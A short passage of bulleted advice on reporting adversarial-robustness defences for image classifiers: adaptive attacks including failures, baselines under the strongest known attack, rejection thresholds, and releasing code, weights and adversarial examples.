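- **The adaptive attacks, including failures.** Tramèr and colleagues suspect that adaptive evaluations stayed weak partly because earlier papers showed only the final successful attack, so readers never learned how anyone had found it.
- **The baselines.** Report the same model without the defence. For earlier defences, use the accuracy under the strongest known attack. If later work has cut a claimed 99% to 80%, the figure to compare with is 80%.
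- **Rejections.** If the defence can refuse to answer, show how the rejection threshold affects accuracy on clean images.
- **The code, weights and adversarial examples.** Release the same model that produced the results, with a single command that classifies an image using the complete defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, the 2018 study of nine defences took five times as long to re-implement them as to attack them.
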